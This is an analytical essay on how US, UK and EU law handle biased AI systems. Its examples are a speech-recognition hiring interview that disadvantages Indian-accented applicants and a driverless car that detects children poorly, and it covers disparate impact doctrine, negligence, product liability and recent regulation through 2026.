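Title VII does not list accent as a protected trait, so the claim has to be about national origin. The test therefore compares the pass rate of everyone of Indian origin (44%) with that of everyone else (60%). The ratio is 0.73, and chance could not plausibly explain a gap that size in a pool this large. The result depends heavily on how many people in the protected group have the accent. If only 50 of the 500 people of Indian origin had it, the group's pass rate would be 58% and the ratio 0.97. Those 50 people would be served just as badly but would have a much weaker statistical case. Someone with a strong Boston accent might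 have no case unless the accent is tied to a protected group.

The applicants have to identify the practice that caused the gap, which could be the recogniser, the scoring program, the pass mark, or all of them together. Here they can separate the parts because the system stores transcripts, which someone can correct by hand and score again. In the table, that cuts the gap from 16 percentage points to 1.6, so the recogniser causes about nine-tenths of it. A newer system might score the audio directly, without producing a transcript. In that case, the 1991 Act lets claimants treat the process as one practice if they can show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

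The employer can't avoid liability by hiring enough people of Indian origin at a later stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that Black candidates who had failed the test could still challenge it, because the law protects individuals and the test had ended their chance of promotion.

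**The pool.** The natural comparison is between people who took the same interview for the same job. Pooling different jobs can produce a gap even when neither job has one. Suppose the company also uses the system to hire engineers, and it passes 30% of engineering applicants and 70% of support applicants, whatever their origin. If 60% of the Indian-origin applicants and 20% of the others apply for engineering, the pooled pass rates are 46% and 62%, a ratio of 0.74. A pool can also hide a gap, for instance if the people whom the software understands worst hear about the problem from friends and never apply.

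**Necessity.** The employer now has to justify the score. Saving recruiters' time is not enough, because it does not connect the score to the job. The usual evidence is a validation study, which checks whether people with higher scores become better workers. The study should analyze people with Indian accents separately, because a score can predict performance well overall but poorly for people whose answers the software garbles.

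The employer may argue that support staff have to be understood on the phone. That is a reasonable requirement, and courts have accepted it where an accent interferes with the work. But the recogniser measures whether a program can transcribe the applicant's speech, and customers may have no trouble understanding it. If the job consists of answering written messages, the argument does not apply.

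**The alternative.** Several changes might meet the employer's needs with a smaller gap. The employer could use another recogniser, perhaps a smaller and cheaper one, since Whisper's medium version handled Indian accents better than its largest, but it would still have to check how well the replacement transcribes everyone else. It could let all applicants read and correct their transcripts. It could also lower the pass mark for everyone. If a mark of 55 passed 58% of the Indian-origin applicants and 70% of the others, the ratio would rise to 0.83, but recruiters would have to meet 990 people instead of 820.

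The parties would dispute whether a process with 170 extra interviews still meets the employer's needs. The 1991 Act does not settle this, because it requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before *Wards Cove*, when the justices had not agreed on how much weight to give cost.

### Searching for a better model

Traditionally, a claimant had to think of an alternative and then show that it would work. With machine learning, many alternatives are often available. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Emily Black and co-authors, 2024) builds on model multiplicity, the well-known fact that developers can usually train many models that are about equally accurate overall but make their mistakes on different people. For example, ten speech recognisers trained from different random starting points might have nearly the same average error rate but quite different error rates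 for Indian accents.

If such a model exists and costs no more, the extra disparity from the one in use was unnecessary. Black and her co-authors conclude that the law should require companies that build or deploy models in areas such as hiring and lending to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory ones. Rejected applicants would struggle to do this search because they have no access to the training data, the model or other applicants' results. The company already compares candidate models for accuracy, so comparing their disparities too would often add little work. However, this is a proposal about how courts and regulators should read the law, and there is no general federal duty to make such a search.

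*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2025) examines how such a search could go wrong. Once the outcomes of past applicants are known, it is nearly always possible to construct a rule that would have been just as accurate on those people with a smaller gap, if necessary by picking them out one by one. Such a rule may be useless for future applicants. A proposed alternative therefore needs testing on people whose data wasn't used to design it, and even then a court has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. The paper concludes that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm is adequate, and that the law needs a standard of reasonableness.

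There are also mathematical limits. Take two groups of equal size, in which 50% and 30% of applicants are qualified (invented figures again). A perfectly accurate model has to select the groups at rates 20 percentage points apart. Each percentage point of overall error can close at most two points of that gap, so

smallest possible gap = 20 − 2 × error rate, in percentage points.

A model that is wrong about 5% of applicants must leave a gap of at least 10 points, while one that is wrong about 15% could in principle leave none. An employer's claim that no better model exists may therefore be right if its model is very accurate, but is much less justified if the model makes many mistakes. This limit hardly matters in the interview example, because most of the gap comes from mishearing, and a better speech recogniser would reduce both the gap and the errors.

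Finding the best possible alternative is also computationally hard in general. Laufer and his co-authors do not think this excuses firms from looking, because simple strategies that take little computation can often find an improvement, and the law requires only a better model. They also warn that a model can satisfy the company and narrow the gap while leaving applicants worse off, including those in the disadvantaged group. This is another case of levelling down, which a search that measures only profit and disparity would miss.

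### Why a fix for one group is risky

The quickest repair, passing people of Indian origin at 50 and everyone else at 60, would be illegal. The 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Using separate cut-offs would also be disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected trait.

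*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows that an employer can break the law even without using separate cut-offs. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave written and oral exams to firefighters seeking promotion. White candidates did much better than Black and Hispanic ones, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. Firefighters who had done well then sued. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the city had made a decision based on race. An employer may do that to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable, and a statistical gap alone is not enough. New Haven also needed good evidence that the exams were not job related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative.

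The Court added that employers may still think about race when they design a test, before anyone has taken it, to give everybody a fair chance. Timing therefore matters a lot for the interview system. Replacing the recogniser before the first applicant uses it looks fairly safe. Training it on more Indian speech is probably fairly safe too, because the finished program applies the same rule to everyone. Throwing out a completed round of scores because too few people of Indian origin passed looks a lot like what New Haven did. Rescoring everyone's answers because the transcripts were wrong falls somewhere between these cases. The employer's best defence would be that it was correcting errors and would have done so whoever the errors had harmed.

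The Office of Legal Counsel now takes a stricter view, arguing that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer that chooses between two equally accurate recognisers by picking the one with the smaller racial gap could also be discriminating intentionally, if some applicants lose places as a result. An employer that picks a recogniser because it makes fewer mistakes has a stronger defence, and should keep records showing that this was the reason.

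### What the law does not cover

A child whom a car fails to detect has no disparate impact claim under any of the main federal statutes. Title VII covers employment, the Fair Housing Act covers housing, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending, but a pedestrian is not seeking a job, housing or credit from the car company. The federal ban on age discrimination at work protects only people 40 and over. Even if audits had found a large and consistent gap by skin tone, a Black pedestrian hit by a privately owned car would usually have to rely on other law, such as product liability.

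The Supreme Court most recently upheld the doctrine in a housing case, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A charity complained that the state was giving tax credits for low-income housing mostly to projects in Black districts of Dallas and too few to projects in white suburbs. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. But it required claimants to show a robust causal link between a policy and the disparity, and said defendants must have room to explain the valid interests their policies serve. The majority feared that without these limits, defendants might adopt racial quotas to avoid being sued.

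Disparate impact claims are less secure in credit law. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove disparate impact from its lending rules.

Title VI of the 1964 Act covers any programme that receives federal money, including most hospitals and police forces, but it bans only intentional discrimination. Agencies had issued regulations under it that also banned practices with discriminatory effects, and Martha Sandoval used them to challenge Alabama's policy of giving its driving test only in English. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those regulations, which left enforcement to the agencies. A Black patient whose oximeter missed low oxygen, or a Black woman wrongly picked out by a police face search,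 would therefore need the government to take up the case. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the relevant parts of its own Title VI regulations, which makes that even less likely.

### The federal retreat since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, whose stated aim is to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, stopped using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission did the same in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

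On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The Justice Department announced that businesses could use aptitude tests, criminal background checks and SAT scores without fear of breaking the law merely because groups get different results. The EEOC then dropped its guidance on affirmative action on 30 June and its guidance on arrest and conviction records on 29 October, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*.

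In October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. If the guidelines are withdrawn, the rule will lose its official source, but courts could still use it as a rule of thumb, since they never treated it as binding. The National Law Review reports that the agency also plans to withdraw its guidance on national origin, which could leave employers with less official advice about accents.

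Another proposal would end a requirement, in place since 1966, that large employers report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workforce each year. The EEOC voted 2–1 in July to issue the proposal, according to Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. The agency argued that the reports are a burden, are unnecessary for enforcement and may encourage discrimination. Because the reports count employees by broad job category, they would not reveal a faulty speech recogniser, but they can help show where to look for one.

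None of this changes the 1991 Act, which only Congress can repeal and only a court can strike down. Applicants can still sue, and a Justice Department opinion does not bind the judge. But *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) quotes some labour economists as saying that fewer new clients had asked for broad audits of their employment practices in recent years. That may turn out to be the larger effect, because few applicants will ever learn that a program misheard them unless somebody compares the error rates.

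### The constitutional dispute

The Constitution's equal protection guarantee restricts how government may use race. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a law does not violate this guarantee just because it affects one race more than another. The Constitution therefore does not require disparate impact liability. The dispute is over whether the Constitution permits Congress to impose such liability.

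The Office of Legal Counsel argues that because nearly every hiring test affects some groups more than others, an employer who fears a lawsuit has a reason to watch its results by race and adjust its decisions until those results look right. New Haven did this. The Office reasons that since government may not itself discriminate by race, it may not pressure private employers to do so either. It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act as imposing liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

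It proposes that courts keep disparate impact doctrine but treat it as a way of finding hidden intent, with three changes. First, an employer would need to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that ordinary selection procedures are job related. Second, claimants would have to prove causation strictly. Third, claimants would have to identify an alternative that is equally effective, including on cost, and would lose if the cost were reasonably debatable.

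Former EEOC officials, including two former chairs, published a rebuttal on 1 July, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarises in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They point out that Title VII has always banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that refers to effects. They say that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing voting districts and has little to do with neutral hiring rules. They also object that the opinion relies on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, while the majority found a way to apply both halves of Title VII.

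Burrows (2026), one of those former chairs, answers the argument about incentives in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. The law forbids only unjustified disparities, so an employer can protect itself by checking that its test measures what the job requires, without balancing the results by race. Dropping a test that fails this check helps anyone it wrongly excludes. Her example is a trucking company that rejected women drivers because of a test it could not connect to the job, although many of the women had already done such work successfully.

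The former officials seem to have much the better argument on the statute. In the 1991 Act, Congress put the burden of showing job relatedness on the employer, and a presumption that selection procedures are job related would shift much of that burden back to the claimant. Reading the doctrine as a test for hidden intent is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Court accepted a finding that there was no such intent. The constitutional question is less settled. *Ricci* expressly left it undecided, and the majority in *Inclusive Communities* acknowledged that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions. The strength of the pressure on employers is a factual question, and the former officials complain that the Office offers no evidence about it.

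Which reading of the law prevails matters more for capability gaps than for most kinds of discrimination. If disparate impact is only a way to uncover intent, the applicants in the interview example have almost no case. A recogniser trained on too little Indian speech will mishear Indian accents, which explains the errors without any discriminatory motive. The interview score would be presumed job related, and the applicants could win only by finding an equally good and equally cheap recogniser that the employer then refused to use. Under the traditional reading, they would also win if the employer could not show that its scores predict job performance.

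### The school admissions case

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a dispute over admissions to four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. According to *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026), the district began to consider poverty levels at applicants' previous schools, and the share of Asian American students fell. Under the current policy, pupils enter a lottery if they score high enough on standardised tests, and those from richer schools need higher scores. A parents' group says the policy was designed to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans.

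This is a claim of intentional discrimination, so the Court need not decide whether the 1991 Act is constitutional. The question is whether people who say that a neutral policy targets them must also show that it hurt them disproportionately. The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students were not underrepresented compared with the pool of applicants, but the parents want a different comparison. As with the interview system, the choice of comparison nearly decides the case, because the group has done well relative to the applicant pool even though its share has fallen from its earlier level.

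The Law360 article *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could affect employment law. A win for the parents could make it easier to challenge neutral changes adopted with race in mind. A public employer that switched to a fairer recogniser might then have to defend its motives as well as its results. A narrower ruling about how to measure harm would have less effect outside education.

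### Workday and the states

Private lawsuits have meanwhile continued. The most important one about software is against Workday, whose programs screen applicants for many large employers. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023 after being turned down for more than a hundred jobs. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that a software company could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its products. In 2025 she allowed older applicants to pursue their age discrimination claim together.

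On 22 June 2026 Lin rejected most of Workday's request to dismiss the latest additions to the case, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026). Workday must face claims under California law, even from people outside the state who applied for jobs outside it, because it allegedly screened them from its California headquarters. It must also face a claim that its software detects signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment history. Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it. Workday denies the allegations and says that its software assesses only qualifications and makes no hiring decisions.

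No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. But the case shows that the Justice Department's opinion leaves much of disparate impact law unchanged. For example, the opinion does not address age claims, because the Constitution does not treat age like race.

State law may become the main route for such claims. Since October 2025, California's regulations on automated hiring have made a company's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if they didn't intend it. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025 that cover jobs, housing, lending and places open to the public. New York City requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools, which divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's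 rate. The city sets no minimum ratio, so a ratio below four-fifths is not in itself a violation.

An employer that hires across the country may therefore have to keep auditing, whatever the EEOC does. An applicant in a state without such a law has to rely on Title VII and a private lawyer.

### Indirect discrimination in the UK and the EU

British and EU law call disparate impact "indirect discrimination". Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a "provision, criterion or practice" that applies to everyone is unlawful if it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, puts the claimant at that disadvantage, and is not a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU directives use nearly the same test, and neither British nor EU law has a four-fifths rule.

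The employer has to justify its practice by showing that it is proportionate, and a tribunal will ask whether the employer could have achieved its aim in a less harmful way. The claimant does not have to produce an alternative at a separate third step, as they would under American law. In the interview example, the employer would have to explain why it had not used a better recogniser, and saving money would not be a sufficient reason on its own.

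Claimants also find it easier to challenge systems that nobody can explain. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged a test they had to pass to be eligible for promotion. The pass rate for ethnic minority candidates was about 40% of the rate for white candidates, and no one knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not need to explain the reason, only to show that the test put the group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered it too. EU law goes further and can hold a lack of transparency against the employer. In *Danfoss* (1989), a pay system was so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less on average than men. The Court of Justice held that the employer then had to prove that the system was not discriminatory. In *Meister* (2012), it added that an employer's refusal to give a rejected applicant any information can count as evidence against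 the employer. Both rulings would help someone rejected by a program that gave no reason.

The scope is also wider. The Equality Act covers services to the public and the work of public bodies, so a Black woman wrongly picked out by a British police search could at least argue that the choice of threshold was indirect discrimination. The police would then have to show that the extra leads justified that threshold. EU law covers race discrimination in goods, services and housing, but age and disability discrimination only at work.

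Even so, the wider scope would do little to protect a child on a crossing. The Equality Act's rules on services protect people who want to use the service, and a pedestrian is not seeking a service from the car. The rules also do not cover age discrimination against anyone under 18.

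## Assigning responsibility where disparate impact law does not reach

Discrimination law offers almost nothing to a child whom a car fails to detect. The child's family can still sue for negligence or over a defective product, and a regulator can require tests before the car goes on sale. Under these rules, the outcome depends on what the company knew, what it could have changed, and how safe its product had to be, not on whether children are a protected group.

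Suppose a driverless taxi seriously injures a nine-year-old girl on a residential street. Eight months earlier, the carmaker had audited the complete car in simulated street scenes and found that it braked too late for 1% of adults and 3% of children. An engineer proposed retraining the detector and, in the meantime, making the cars drive more slowly near schools. Managers put off both changes because they would have delayed the launch.

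### Who knew, who could have fixed it, and who profited

| Party | What it knew | What it could change | What it gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | How few children its street images showed | The mix of images, if a customer paid for it | The price of the images |
| Model developer | Miss rates on its own test images, perhaps not by age | The detector's training | Licence fees |
| Carmaker | The audit results | Threshold, sensors, speed and release date | Sales and an earlier launch |
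| Taxi operator | Whatever the carmaker passed on | Routes, hours and whether to run the cars | Fares |
| Regulator | What companies had to report | Required tests and recalls | No money, but perhaps a new local industry |

The carmaker bears the most responsibility because it knew about the gap, could have reduced it, and profited from launching early. If the carmaker sent the audit to the taxi operator, and the operator kept its cars near schools at the end of the school day, the operator also accepted the risk and shares responsibility. The data supplier would be at fault mainly if it had misdescribed its images. Sometimes one company fills several of these roles. Waymo, for example, develops its own driving software and runs the taxi service, so it would share responsibility with fewer partners.

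The closest real case involves Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In November 2023 The Intercept reported on Cruise's internal safety documents. According to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*, Cruise knew its cars had trouble detecting children and kept them running. InsideEVs' *Cruise's Troubles Continue* quotes a document warning that "Cruise AVs may not exercise additional care around children", which is a different problem from failing to detect them. In one test, a car recognised a child-sized dummy and still hit it, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

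Cruise replied that it had estimated the risk at one collision with a child per 300 million miles and had since reduced it. It added that its cars had never hit a child on the road, according to Newsio's *Cruise Robotaxis in Crisis* (2023). That record is weak evidence, because Cruise had driven only about five million miles without a human driver. Even at ten times the estimated rate, fewer than 0.2 collisions would be expected over that distance.

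### Negligence and the audit as evidence

In a negligence case, the girl's family has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability P of the harm multiplied by the loss L:

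B < P × L.

If slower driving near schools would cost $2 million a year and prevent an average of two injuries a year, valued at $5 million each, omitting it was negligent.

The audit shows that the company could foresee the injury, and the engineer's proposal shows that it knew of a precaution. This evidence could also lead to punitive damages, which many US states allow when a company has consciously disregarded a serious risk. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and changes costing about $15 a car would have made it much safer.

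Causation is harder to prove. Even a better car would brake too late for some children, so the company can argue that it would have hit this girl as well. If the actual car brakes too late for a share r of children and a safer design would do so for a share s, the safer design would prevent this proportion of the failures:

(r − s) / r.

If a feasible design could have cut late braking for children from 3% to 1%, it would have prevented two-thirds of those cases, which is above the 50% that a civil court normally requires. A large gap can still fall short of that threshold. The average single-image miss rates in *Bias Behind the Wheel* are about 44% for children and 24% for adults, so closing the gap completely would prevent only 46% of the misses of children. Courts may also hesitate to decide a single case on statistics. Replaying the sensor log from the crash through the safer detector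 would give much better evidence, but the company holds the log.

A jury can divide responsibility among several parties. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami decided a case in which a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed a pedestrian while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury assigned one-third of the responsibility to Tesla and two-thirds to the driver, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which contested the verdict. Regulators seldom have to pay, because governments are usually immune from claims over their choice of safety rules.

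### A safer feasible design

A product liability claim is about the car rather than the company's conduct. In many US states, the family has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the car was not reasonably safe without it. California is more favourable to claimants. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), if a claimant there shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Pedestrians can bring product liability claims even though they did not buy the car.

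The alternative could be another detector, a lower threshold, an extra sensor or a slower speed. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Cascade R-CNN missed far fewer children than MGAN on the same images, so a company that had shipped MGAN would struggle to argue that nothing better existed. But the alternative also has to be acceptable overall. In the earlier example, the child-focused car injured five fewer children a year than the standard car, but nine more adults. A court that compares total risks and benefits would probably not find the standard car defective. Product liability can penalise avoidable danger, but it has no settled rule for dividing the remaining danger between groups.

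### The incentive not to test

If an audit can help families win lawsuits, a company's lawyers may advise against running one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gap will injure five children and a court would award each $4 million. Without an audit as evidence, only two of the families can prove their case. If the company has run an audit and ignored it, all five win and punitive damages triple each award. The audit costs $1 million. A repair costs $10 million and prevents four of the injuries.

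The table shows the company's total cost in millions of dollars. Under the duty to test, a court presumes that an untested car is defective, so all five families win ordinary damages. In the last column, families cannot use audits as evidence.

| Company's choice | Without either remedy | Duty to test | Audits kept out of court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not test | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| Tests but does not repair | 61 | 61 | 9 |
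| Tests and repairs | 15 | 15 | 12.6 |

The repair is worth making because it prevents $16 million of harm, but the company saves money by not testing if the law neither requires testing nor keeps audits out of court. A duty to test makes testing and repairing the cheapest choice. Keeping audits out of court removes the main risk of testing, but also the main reason to act on the results.

Not knowing about a risk protects a company less than the first column suggests. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a US appeal court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had to test their products. A carmaker should therefore know about the published audits of pedestrian detectors. The family would still have to find out how large the gap is in this particular car, and punitive damages usually require proof that the company knew of the risk.

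US credit law offers a model for protecting audits. A lender that tests itself for discrimination can keep some kinds of results confidential if it corrects any likely violation it finds. In the example, a similar rule would cut the cost of testing and repairing to $12.6 million and leave the cost of ignoring an audit at $61 million. This would strengthen the incentive to repair, but not testing would still be cheapest at $8 million, so the rule would work best alongside a duty to test.

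Protected disclosure can also cover employees. People who report vehicle defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, can receive 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties if these exceed $1 million. In 2021 NHTSA awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer. Such rewards can encourage employees to reveal a hidden audit, but only if the company ran one.

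### The US braking standard

In 2024 NHTSA adopted a standard that requires automatic emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles. In the pedestrian tests, the car must avoid touching a mannequin. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test equipment maker 4activeSystems, lists crossing tests with adult and child mannequins, including one in which a child runs out from behind parked cars. NHTSA corrected an error in the test for hidden pedestrians in November 2024 (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024).

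The standard also includes tests in the dark, but these use an adult mannequin, and the child test takes place in daylight. A car could therefore pass every test and still detect children badly at night, when the detectors in *Bias Behind the Wheel* missed 63% of children in single images. The standard has no test with a wheelchair user. A short series of test runs also can't measure a small gap. A car that fails to stop for 3% of children would pass ten independent runs in a row 74% of the time.

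On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. The change is not final, despite the announcement's title, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, and the public can comment for 60 days after formal publication. To justify the delay, NHTSA cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency is also asking for evidence about needless braking, which can itself cause crashes.

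Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The group finds it odd that the government is speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking. A delay may avoid dangerous false alarms if the technology is not ready, but people who walk after dark will bear much of the risk in the meantime.

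### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised self-driving car to have a company designated in advance as responsible for how it drives. This "authorised self-driving entity", usually the car's maker or software developer, must keep the car driving safely and legally. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to give the government false safety information or withhold information it must provide.

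Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim when an insured self-driving car causes an accident, and can then try to recover the money from the carmaker. The girl's family would not have to prove negligence or a defect, so they could receive compensation without seeing the audit. The audit might then become known only if the insurer made a claim against the carmaker.

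Before authorising a car, the transport secretary must consider a statement of safety principles. Under a draft in the government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Principle 6 includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", and under principle 7 cars should show consideration around children, older adults and disabled people, among others.

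The word "increase" in principle 6 could exclude many capability gaps. The standard car in the earlier example cut the risk of serious injury by 80% for adults and 50% for children compared with human drivers. Children's risk did not increase, so the car would seem to satisfy that part of the principle, even though it protected children less than adults. To cover this case, the principle would also have to include disproportionately small reductions in risk.

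The draft sets no numerical target. The government argues that early British fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one. This is a good reason not to rely on crash counts. But the government also accepts simulation and track tests as evidence, and companies could report those results by group. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government expects the full framework by late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

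### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring an audit by group for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, many kinds of face recognition and many medical devices. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to use data that sufficiently represent the people the system will affect, and to look for biases that could endanger health and safety or lead to discrimination. Their technical documentation must also cover accuracy for specific groups.

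These rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. Standards bodies had published only one by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

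Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless the developer significantly changes their design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Most of these rules would not apply to the car that hit the girl anyway. Cars fall under Section B of Annex I, to which only a few articles apply, and Article 10 is not one of them. The European Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes technical rules for vehicles, so similar duties may follow, but the Act itself does not require an audit of the car's detector.

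A new Article 4a makes some audits easier by letting developers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias if other data would not be enough. This could help with testing for bias by skin tone or disability. Age was never classed as sensitive data, so testing by age did not need this permission. Developers must delete the data afterwards and may not give other parties access, which could make independent audits difficult. For systems that are not high-risk, the article allows such tests but does not require them.

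### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), suit the girl's case better. They cover products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026, and they count software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The family does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

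They could claim against the carmaker and, if the detector was defective, against its developer. Each could be liable for the whole amount. The Directive probably does not cover the supplier of the training images, because the images are not part of the car. An operator that only runs the taxis is not on the Directive's list of liable companies either, although national traffic law may make it pay.

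If the family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, including the audit. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the car was defective. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family can show that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

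The Directive also gives companies less reason to avoid testing. A company can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. A carmaker could hardly use this defence if its system missed children more often than adults, since *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* reported that problem in 2019. The carmaker can also be liable for failing to supply a software update that the car needs to stay safe.

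However, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The family could use a rival's smaller gap as evidence of what people are entitled to expect, but it would not settle the case.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and twelve others had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, courts will generally have to keep applying existing law to disputes between families and companies, though they should interpret it in line with the Directive where possible. Countries may exclude the defence based on scientific knowledge, as Finland has long done and will continue to do. Cars already on the market remain under the old rules.

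### Bridges and Rite Aid

In two face recognition cases, a court and a regulator found fault with organisations that had not checked their systems. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges challenged the use of live face recognition in Cardiff. The public sector equality duty requires British public bodies to give proper consideration to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality. The Court of Appeal held that the police had breached this duty because they had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

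Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the court saw no clear evidence that it was. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to reveal its training data. The court thought this might be understandable, but held that the police could not delegate their own duty to a supplier. Having an officer check each match did not satisfy that duty either. The court declared that the force had acted unlawfully, and said it hoped that forces using the technology in future would do everything reasonable to ensure it was not biased.

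The court did not set a maximum gap. The duty concerns how a public body makes a decision, so a police force that measured a gap, considered it seriously and went ahead might still comply. A private carmaker has no such duty, but the duty could apply when the transport secretary decides whether to authorise a car that detects children less well than adults. It covers age, with some exceptions such as schools.

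Rite Aid, a private company that ran an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, had relied on low-quality images and had not tracked false matches. Staff wrongly accused customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group.

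Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a settlement. The order banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. If it later used another biometric security system, it had to test the system before use and at least once a year after that, including for differences by race, sex, age and disability. It had to stop using any system whose risks it could not control.

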